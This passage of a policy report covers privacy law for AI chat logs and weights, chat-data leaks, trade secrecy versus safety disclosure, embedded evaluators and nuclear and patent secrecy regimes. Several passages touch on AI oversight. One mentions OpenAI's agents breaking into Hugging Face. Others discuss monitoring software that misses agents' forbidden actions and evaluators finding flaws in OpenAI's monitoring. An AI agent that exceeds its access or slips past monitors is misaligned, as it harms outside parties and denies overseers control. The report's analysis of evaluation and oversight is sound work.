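The log is in the strict tier because it contains health data, which Article 9 covers. Its dollar total, P, would not put it there, since it is far below the $50 million cut-off used earlier for weights. European law protects each person's rights, so a company can't excuse weak security by showing that it has assets worth more. The total also doesn't show how unevenly the harm falls. Fifty people, or 0.25% of those in the log, bear 64% of it.

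Suppose the company strips out the account names, but an outsider could still identify one person in twenty from what they typed. If those people are typical, P falls to about $0.39 million. The competitor's gain hardly changes, because it can train on the conversations without the names. Anyone the outsider identifies is harmed as much as before.

A user's log can remain sensitive for privacy reasons after competitors have lost interest in it, because revealing a chronic illness or an old abortion may still lead to someone losing a job or a relationship.

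### Deletion and the duty to keep evidence

Under the GDPR, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and must delete the data when it no longer needs them. The other two reasons for classifying AI assets, trade secrecy and public safety, impose no general duty of this kind, so a company can keep a trade secret indefinitely, and dangerous material for as long as it is protected from theft.

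Deletion is also a security measure. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days, a thief can take only the last month of them. But deletion can destroy evidence.

The New York Times is suing OpenAI for training on its articles without permission. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The newspapers in the case feared losing evidence that people had used ChatGPT to read their articles without paying. The order covered most consumer accounts but not business customers on OpenAI's Enterprise plan. The court rejected OpenAI's privacy objections.

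OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended in September 2025, but it still had to keep the conversations it had already set aside. While the duty was in force, users who deleted conversations had less protection than OpenAI had promised. Privacy law helps only partly in such a conflict, because both the GDPR and California's law sometimes allow a company to refuse deletion when it needs the data for legal claims or obligations.

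The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. According to Lee's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), the news organisations first asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations involving the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. The other logs were relevant because they might show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with newspapers, which bears on OpenAI's fair use defence.

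Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought three safeguards protected them well enough: a sample that was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting the parties' use of the material. He also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the police tap.

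Removing identifying details from the logs protects most users, but someone who described a rare illness and a small town may still be recognisable. Each extra copy of the logs is also another place they could be stolen from.

OpenAI has since faced the opposite complaint. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish the company for deleting logs (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied breaking the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI could win without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

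### Records of misuse

Safety teams also want to keep conversations. Someone planning an attack may spread their questions over months, and investigators who find a new kind of misuse need old records to see who else has tried it.

A company can limit long-term storage to the conversations its software flags. One that handles a million conversations a day, flags one in 10,000 to keep for two years, and deletes the rest after 30 days would hold 30 million ordinary conversations and 73,000 flagged ones. The flagged conversations would add about 0.24% to the number stored. Keeping everything for two years would mean storing 730 million. Anthropic's 2025 terms followed this pattern, allowing it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the associated safety scores for up to seven.

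This compromise has two weaknesses. The company cannot go back to conversations that its software failed to flag, which may be the ones that matter when attackers invent a new method. The archive, though small, is also unusually sensitive, because software that looks for dangerous requests will flag some people who asked about overdoses or extremist groups for innocent reasons.

The GDPR can permit such records. The EDPB gives improving threat detection as an example of an interest that may justify using personal data without consent. The company must also show that it could not achieve the same goal less intrusively and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest.

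That justification does not satisfy Article 9, so a record that reveals someone's health or politics needs a separate exception. According to The Brussels Times, EU governments support a new exception for developing and operating AI systems, with added safeguards. If Parliament agrees, the exception would probably make misuse records easier to keep.

### When weights count as personal data

Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages that it had memorised word for word, some of which contained people's contact details (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023).

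Regulators have disagreed about whether privacy law applies to a model's weights. According to LexBlog, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model on its own holds no personal data. On that view, the law applies to what a chatbot writes about people but not to the weights.

The EDPB took a different position that December. It considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. In its view, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in the data, there is an insignificant chance of someone extracting their data from the weights and an insignificant chance of someone obtaining it by querying the model, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

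Some models fail this test by design, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice. For others, regulators look at how the developer selected and cleaned its data, whether it used methods that limit what the model can learn about any one person, and how well the model resisted known attacks. Resistance to those attacks is not evidence that the model would resist others. Filters on a chatbot's answers can stop it from repeating someone's address, but they may not stop a thief who has the weights from extracting it.

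Whether a model's weights count as anonymous can also depend on security. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says regulators may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use, because an unknown number of people can try to extract data from the public one. It also says regulators should consider the risk of unintended disclosure. A developer that guards its weights well therefore has a better claim that they are anonymous, and may lose that claim by publishing them.

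If the weights are personal data, the security requirements in Article 32 of the GDPR apply to them, and their theft is a personal data breach. A developer that might have kept the theft quiet for commercial reasons could then have 72 hours to report it. A regulator that finds unlawful training can order the developer to retrain the model, delete part or all of the dataset or, where proportionate, delete the model itself. An order to delete one of Anthropic's public models would conflict with the company's promise to keep their weights.

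The Court of Justice has since made clear that whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. Lewis Silkin's *It's nothing personal* (2025) describes how the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, gave the consulting firm Deloitte comments from people affected by a bank's failure. The board had replaced their names with codes and never gave Deloitte the key. In September 2025 the court held that such data can be personal for the organisation with the key but not for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone.

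The EDPB adopted this approach in draft guidelines in July 2026, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The final text may differ, since consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under this approach, the same weights could be personal data for a developer that still has the training records and anonymous for a hospital that only runs the model. A company that publishes its weights would find it harder to claim they are anonymous, because some people who download them will know how to extract data.

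Courts have also disagreed about memorisation in copyright cases. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. Neither decision settles the privacy question, but the Munich court's reasoning is close to the EDPB's idea of absorbed data.

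### Leaks of user data

The largest recent leaks of AI conversations came from companies that sell access to other firms' models. Chat & Ask AI, an app by the Turkish company Codeway, passed users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but stored the conversations itself. Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak* reports that a researcher known as Harry gained access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The messages included questions about suicide methods and making drugs. To check his finding, he analysed about a million messages from some 60,000 users.

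Codeway had misconfigured Firebase, Google's database service for apps, so that anyone could register as an authenticated user and read the stored data. Harry, who found the fault, told the company on 20 January 2026, and it fixed the fault in all its products within hours, according to Хакер's *Приватные чаты пользователей приложения Chat & Ask AI попали в открытый доступ* (2026). He found the same fault in 103 of 200 other iPhone apps he scanned.

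Codeway fixed the leak quickly but did not respond to questions from Fox News. Fixing a leak does not fulfil the duties in Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR, which can apply to an app with European users wherever its owner is based. It also does not help people whose messages someone may already have copied.

The company behind 302.ai, a similar service based in Hong Kong, took longer to close its leak. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes a public storage folder with 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, some of which contained home addresses and birth dates. Cybernews had no evidence that criminals had copied the data. According to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, the researchers found the folder in early August 2026, and the company closed it a month later but never replied to them.

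OpenAI's best-documented case of this kind also involved an outside firm. In November 2025 it announced that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on its site for developers. The attacker took some customers' names, email addresses and browser details, but no conversations or passwords. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and notified those affected. The leak was less harmful than Codeway's, and OpenAI said much more about it.

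Promises not to store data may not solve the problem. HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, sent nearly two million requests containing fake passwords and traceable links to AI services between July and November 2026. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that strangers tried to use some of the passwords, and that he found signs of compromise at at least three companies hosting models. People opened some links days after he had sent them under a "zero retention" setting. A model developer's deletion policy can't protect a message that an intermediary has copied on the way, though the experiment does not show that every provider leaks.

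### Whether privacy duties crowd out other security

A company that breaches Article 32, 33 or 34 can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the spending model used earlier, the possible fine raises k, the firm's share of the harm to others, for user data but not for a test set or a software flaw.

Suppose a leak of the firm's stored conversations would cost it $20 million without privacy law, and $200 million once fines and claims are included. Suppose also that theft of its dangerous test set would do $2 billion of public harm, of which the firm would bear 3%, or $60 million. Under the earlier formula, the best spending on each asset is 10 × ln(0.02 × the firm's loss), with both spending and loss in millions of dollars.

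| Situation | Spent on conversations ($m) | Spent on test set ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy law | 0 | 1.8 |
| Privacy law, no limit on the budget | 13.9 | 1.8 |
| Privacy law, total budget of $10 million | 10 | 0 |

Privacy law takes resources away from the test set only when the firm has a fixed budget or can't hire more of the specialists it needs. In the third row, the last million dollars spent on conversations saves the firm about $1.5 million, while the first million spent on the test set would save it $1.2 million. Given its own costs, the firm is sensible to spend on conversations first, even though the test set could do far more damage.

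Developers don't publish how they divide their security budgets, so it is hard to say how often spending on user privacy takes money from protecting model weights, the more dangerous asset. Many safeguards protect both, including two-factor login, access logs and checks on suppliers. Deleting user data costs little and reduces the amount that staff must guard. Codeway and 302.ai are poor examples of crowding out because they resell other firms' models and have no frontier weights to protect.

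When a developer has a fixed budget, the remedy is to make losing the dangerous asset more expensive for it rather than to weaken privacy law, which would leave users exposed and, in the example, add only $1.8 million to spending on protecting the test set.

Privacy law can also limit security directly, because employees have privacy rights. In Europe, the staff monitoring in RAND's levels for algorithmic insights would use personal data, so the employer would have to show that it is necessary and proportionate. Reading every message an engineer sends would be hard to justify as a way to protect a business plan, but easier to justify if the engineer is one of the few people who can copy the weights of a dangerous model.

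## Safety information withheld as trade secrets

Commercial and safety reasons often justify very different levels of secrecy for the same asset, but for most assets both favour some. They conflict when disclosing information could help safety but hurt the developer's business. Suppose a developer finds that the software monitoring its AI agents misses certain forbidden actions. If it disclosed the fault, outside researchers could check the repair and competitors could look for the same fault in their own systems. The developer may prefer to tell nobody, because the details show how its systems work and could put customers off.

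The same conflict arises over test results that show a model is dangerous, reports of incidents, and methods for making models safer. How much to disclose depends on who would receive the information. In this invented example, each row includes the recipients in the rows above it:

| Who receives the report on the fault | Public harm prevented ($m) | Public harm added ($m) | Developer's loss ($m) |
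|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator bound to secrecy | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Competing developers | 100 | 5 | 15 |
| Everyone | 110 | 60 | 20 |

Telling the evaluator and competitors is best for the public, with a net gain of $95 million. Telling everyone gains only $50 million because attackers would learn about the fault too. A developer that counted only its own loss would tell no one. If it bore 5% of the public harm (k = 0.05), it would tell the evaluator, since 5% of $39 million exceeds its $1 million loss, but it would not tell competitors.

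### What evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

In October two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had nonetheless sought significant control over what these "embedded" evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that an evaluator's staff might take proprietary information to competitors. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

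Evaluators were concerned that a company could use trade secrecy to control the verdict on its own models. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026 signed by more than 200 researchers, had asked for full editorial control and for openness about methods, findings and the terms of access.

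The two people said both companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. The sources were anonymous, and both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

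Under an earlier, stricter arrangement, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

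Anthropic announced its own terms a week after Reuters' 8 October date. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessment results. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR* reports that six METR employees will have access to nearly everything except user data, legal information and model architecture details. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. Other evaluators fall into tiers, and some need authorisation to publish.

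OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its agreement. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it requested but did not get. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

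Apollo Research's terms are similar. As quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

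These terms improve on the summer pilot because readers can now learn that something is missing, but they fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can approve an assessor's staff and withhold information to protect intellectual property. OpenAI replied to the radio report that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors,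 and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Evaluators may also limit what they publish without being ordered to. METR and Redwood investigated the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They disclosed that OpenAI had redacted non-public information and that they had edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to its comments. They stood by their findings but, according to Reuters, acknowledged that they had written and redacted the report partly with the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents in mind. Changing the contract would not remove that pressure as long as the company decides whom to invite next time.

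### Who checks a redaction

Several American states have turned to laws that require developers to publish how they test their most capable models and manage catastrophic risk. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examines four bills, from California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. All four let developers redact details to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets.

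Hattingh argued that nobody would verify the trade secret claims. In his example, a developer has a new, efficient way of testing models that a competitor could copy after learning its basic premise. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and readers could not judge whether its tests were any good. A developer could also redact embarrassing information that was arguably a trade secret, knowing that only a lawsuit was likely to settle whether it was one.

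California's SB 53 became law two weeks after his article. It requires the developer to describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and to keep the full text for five years. No official has to read that text. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, so a court might examine a redaction, but only if someone already suspects it. Reports of serious incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public records requests.

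In the version of New York's RAISE Act that Hattingh read, the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for the unredacted document, but they had no duty to, and the bill did not explain what they could do with it. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. The Michigan and Illinois bills required an annual outside audit, but the developer would choose the auditor, who might have neither the interest nor the expertise to dispute a trade secret claim.

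Hattingh proposed barring developers from redacting trade secrets that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk. Developers would also submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's case. American law on hazardous chemicals already allows challenges of this kind, and members of the public can petition for one.

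The European Union relies more on confidential disclosure to officials. Companies that sign its code of practice give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, unredacted access to their safety frameworks and model reports. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, officials and others who apply the act must protect the trade secrets they obtain, including source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, and must delete it when it is no longer needed. The public gets at most a summary, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

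A European regulator can therefore compare a company's public claims with the full text, which no Californian official does routinely. Article 78 makes companies more willing to hand the text over, but also limits what officials can do if they find something alarming. The article includes the exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive, one of which protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, but that exception might not cover poor safety practices that break no rule.

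### When disclosure takes property

In the United States, a government that forces a company to publish a trade secret may have to compensate the company. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984).

Monsanto had to submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. It objected when the law allowed the agency to use the data in considering competitors' applications and to disclose some of it to the public. The Court held that whether this was a taking depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law had guaranteed secrecy for data marked as trade secrets, so Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, and breaking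 the promise could be a taking. After Congress changed the law in 1978, companies knew that the agency might use and disclose their data. Submitting data on those terms in exchange for a registration "can hardly be called a taking", the Court wrote in a passage quoted in Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*. Even for the earlier data, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not have the law blocked.

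In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), a federal appeals court sided with tobacco companies and struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of cigarettes. The court found that the companies could expect secrecy even though the state had not promised it. Musser (2026) notes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought publication destroyed the whole value of the secret, which is a taking in itself. The other applied a looser test that weighs the loss of value, the owner's expectations and the character of the government's action.

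xAI brought this argument to AI in December 2025, when it sued to stop California's AB 2013. The law requires developers to publish a high-level description of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret. xAI appealed. More detailed requirements would be easier to challenge, and Musser expects the collision to become more likely because AI companies depend so heavily on trade secrets.

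Hattingh and Musser both want legislators to avoid creating an expectation of secrecy. Hattingh thinks that an unqualified exemption for trade secrets could create one and make stricter laws harder to pass later. Musser suggests that a state that requires information as a condition of a licence should not promise to keep it secret. Some scholars reply that a state can't make a company give up constitutional rights in exchange for a licence. Musser also recommends including an arbitration process to set compensation, as the Monsanto law did and the Massachusetts law did not. A court is then less likely to strike down the entire law.

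Compensation would roughly follow C, the owner's commercial loss, and ignore the benefit to the public. A state that forced a developer to publish the $120 million training technique in the earlier example could owe a large sum. A failed safety test result may have almost no value to a competitor, even if it would alarm customers. A court would probably not count sales lost to bad publicity as part of the secret's value, so the state might owe little or nothing for requiring its publication. The takings objection is therefore much stronger against publishing methods than against publishing results.

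### The developers' case

Detailed safety reports can help attackers, for example by explaining which actions a monitoring system misses. Musser points out that even high-level information about how a company collects training data can help someone plant harmful examples where the company will find them. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power or training, was commercially sensitive.

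Giving a company time to make repairs before publication solves part of the problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix the problems they find before publication. In the example at the start of this section, a repair might reduce the harm added by publication from $60 million to $5 million. Telling everyone would then benefit the public by $105 million, more than telling only the evaluator and competitors could. The delay needs a deadline, or a company could postpone publication by never finishing the repair.

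Developers also have a good reason to fear leaks through evaluators. An evaluator who learns one company's training methods and then works at another cannot forget them, and California's courts give a company little help when someone leaves with know-how they remember. A rule against working inside two companies at once would reduce the risk, but few people have the skills for this work, and a strict rule would leave fewer of them available. *Ensuring mutual privacy* explores cryptographic and hardware methods that would protect both the model owner's secrets and the evaluator's. These methods could also reduce the risk by limiting what an evaluator sees, but the parties would still have to agree on what the evaluator may publish.

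Companies mostly give evaluators access voluntarily. If they could not redact information, some might refuse access, and employees might write less down. This is a reason to allow redactions, but not to leave them unchecked. A second evaluator, a regulator or a judge could read the redacted passages in confidence without adding much to the risk of a leak.

### Relabelling a secret

A company can also misstate its reason for secrecy by calling a commercial secret a safety secret. This makes the company look responsible, and it could become a way around the law. Under Hattingh's proposed exception, a developer could no longer withhold crucial information as a trade secret but could still redact it on grounds of public safety.

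A company can gain by withholding a dangerous test result as a trade secret rather than on safety grounds. If it cited safety, it would be admitting that its model is dangerous, which may bring in regulators and worry investors. Calling the result proprietary avoids that admission and gives the company a familiar legal claim against anyone who discloses it, although American law protects people who report suspected crimes to the government in confidence.

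When a developer cites both competition and safety as reasons for withholding information, both are often partly true. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time but that he expected safety to become more important. By the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, open-weight models had overtaken it and neither reason was still strong, but the company had not published those details. OpenAI may also have had a legal motive for withholding information about the training data, since publishers were suing it over that data.

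Anthropic gave the same two reasons in November 2026. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Anthropic's redactions had limited how METR could share more detailed estimates.

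Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that disclosing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

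The two reasons are hard to separate here because both concern competitors. If a competitor speeds up, Anthropic loses some of its lead, and people who think fast progress is dangerous will also see a loss to the public. His argument is strongest for the methods behind the speed-up. It is weaker for a more precise estimate of the speed, which would do little to help competitors match it, though it might encourage them to try.

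### Tests that outsiders can apply

Outsiders can't read a company's motives, but they can observe how it treats the information.

- **Vetted outsiders.** A company that fears attackers loses little by showing the material to a trustworthy evaluator or a government laboratory with good security. If it refuses, the safety explanation becomes less believable.
- **Competitors and customers.** Competitors with equally capable models could often receive a safety secret in confidence, and may need it to fix their own systems. A commercial secret can go to customers and investors under a confidentiality agreement, but not to competitors.
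- **Good and bad news.** If a company publishes a type of test result when its model does well and calls the same type confidential when it does badly, hazard is unlikely to be the reason.
- **Expiry.** If a company still withholds material from which neither attackers nor competitors would gain anything, it probably has some other reason.

Anthropic showed METR, a vetted outsider, sensitive data that it would not publish, which is good evidence that it wasn't hiding the acceleration from everyone. The disclosure doesn't show whether trade secrecy or public safety mattered more to Anthropic, because METR is bound to confidentiality and doesn't sell a competing model.

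Checking whether a company shares the information with competitors or customers would reveal more, but companies rarely make such exchanges public. The test also fails for secrets like Anthropic's, where the supposed danger is that competitors will speed up. For those, the best available check is for someone with no stake in the company to compare each redacted passage with the reason given for it. METR read the material, but Anthropic still decided what to redact. Transluce's findings will go unredacted to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's management but not of OpenAI.

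## Government secrecy categories in nuclear technology, patents and data

A developer that redacts a report chooses the reason it gives for each redaction. Governments have sometimes removed that choice by defining their own secrecy categories. Owners of information in these categories must protect it as the state directs, even if competitors have no use for it or the owners would rather publish it.

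### Nuclear information that is secret from creation

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, are data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The information is classified even if nobody has stamped a document, so lawyers call it "born secret".

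The US government can normally classify only information that it owns or controls, as the Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* explains. This limit does not apply to Restricted Data. In 1979 the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which a journalist had compiled from interviews and unclassified sources. A federal judge blocked publication. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter with much the same information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

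The best-documented case of private technology in this category is SILEX, which stands for separation of isotopes by laser excitation. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons generally use about 90%. SILEX raises the uranium-235 share with lasers tuned to act on only one isotope. An operator who can make reactor fuel this way could keep enriching it to weapons grade, so the process has a high hazard H even though its owners intended it for commercial use.

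Silex Systems, an Australian company, began developing the process in 1992, and the American enrichment company USEC bought the right to evaluate and develop it in 1996. In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified "certain elements" of the process as privately generated Restricted Data. The five-sentence announcement in the Federal Register (2001) named the companies and the law but gave no reason.

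The department published even that much only because public interest groups had earlier objected to the idea of private Restricted Data. In response, according to Secrecy News (2001), it had adopted a rule that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary could classify privately generated information, and that each decision had to be made in writing and announced in a public notice. So a company may first learn that it holds Restricted Data when the department tells it, even though the act covers such information from the moment it is created.

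An official told Secrecy News that the classification process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest the decision, so SILEX is a weak test of how the power works on an unwilling owner. A company that already planned to hide an enrichment process from competitors loses little when the state orders secrecy, much less than an academic who wanted to publish. The Federation of American Scientists at first called the case unique, then corrected itself when the head of the department's classification office recalled at least one other, involving a similar laser technique.

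Once the department has classified information, its owner needs a regulator's approval for the security arrangements. Global Laser Enrichment, which now develops SILEX, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2024 for permission to stop the required security measures at one of its facilities. The company would still hold classified material at its test loop.

The act allows payments for some atomic inventions that nobody may patent, but it gives owners no general right to compensation when the department classifies their information. An owner could try to argue in court that classification had taken its property. Monsanto made a similar argument about its pesticide data.

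Data stop being Restricted Data when the Department of Energy decides that people can publish them "without undue risk to the common defense and security" (U.S. Code). For data mainly about the military use of weapons, the Department of Defense must agree, and the president settles any dispute. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) lets people propose declassification or challenge a decision, but notes that Restricted Data never becomes public automatically. Other classified records of historical value generally become public automatically after 25 years, unless officials exempt them. The SILEX decision turned 25 in June 2026.

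Global Laser Enrichment wants to build a $1.76 billion SILEX plant in Paducah, Kentucky, and the NRC published a draft environmental review in March 2026. CounterPunch's opinion piece *Secrets and Shortcuts* (2026) criticizes the 2001 decision for involving no public comment or appeal. It also blames that decision for keeping secret the price at which the government sold Global Laser Enrichment more than 200,000 metric tons of depleted uranium. That seems wrong, because the decision covers elements of the enrichment process, not sale prices. The price is more likely an ordinary commercial secret.

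### Secrecy orders on patent applications

A patent application has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, so an application for a new weapon could serve as instructions for building one. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens new applications and sends sensitive ones to defence and other agencies. If an agency's head decides that disclosure would harm national security, the USPTO must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent, and the applicant may not disclose the invention. Breaking an order can lead to two years in prison.

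USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The mildest mainly prevents unlawful exports and otherwise lets the applicant use the technical data as widely as possible. Another requires the applicant to treat the application like any other classified material. A general order covers cases that fit neither description. Each order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it any number of times.

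The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* publishes the office's figures:

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In effect at year end | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |

The number of new secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024, and the figures don't include a reason for the increase. The Navy and Air Force requested 79% of the new orders. *Your patent sucks*, a talk on patent law, puts the total for fiscal 2025 at 6,543, with 18 new orders on private inventors.

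Most secrecy orders concern inventions that the government made or paid for, whose inventors expect secrecy. Private inventors get little warning because the list that triggers a review is classified. The most recent readable version, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons. Nestor (2026) writes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that Britain released a similar list from 2008 with few redactions, which makes it harder to see why the American list from 2009 is almost entirely blacked out. The usual defence is the "mosaic theory", under which an adversary can assemble harmless-looking fragments into something dangerous. Nestor accepts that worry but notes that critics think agencies also use the theory to hide embarrassing operations.

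Unlike owners of Restricted Data, patent applicants have a right under *35 USC 183* to seek compensation for damage caused by a secrecy order and for any use the government makes of the invention. Once the patent office has found that it would otherwise have granted the patent, they can apply to the agency that requested the order, even while the order is in force. If the two sides can't settle, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for the rest. An applicant who has not applied to the agency can instead wait until the office lifts the order and issues the patent, then sue the government directly.

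A congressional report in 1980 called this right "more illusory than real". The courts have sometimes helped inventors. In Constant v. United States (1980), Judge Davis held that an inventor could recover even though the order had not delayed his patent, if he could prove a loss. Proof is hard when the order has kept the invention off the market, because there are no sales. Some claims fail before that stage. Richard Cohen of Honeywell applied in 1985 to patent night-vision goggles that worked with colour displays, and the patent office withheld the patent for 14 years. The Court of Federal Claims ruled that he lacked standing to sue, according to Courthouse News' *Inventor Of Secret Goggles Can't Sue Government*.

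Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple, invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles by spraying liquid behind them. They received a secrecy order in 2009. When they asked for compensation, FBI agents visited their house to make sure they understood how serious the matter was, according to Financial Advisor. Exhausting the claims process took five years. They sued in 2014 and settled the next year for $63,000, according to documents collected by the Federation of American Scientists.

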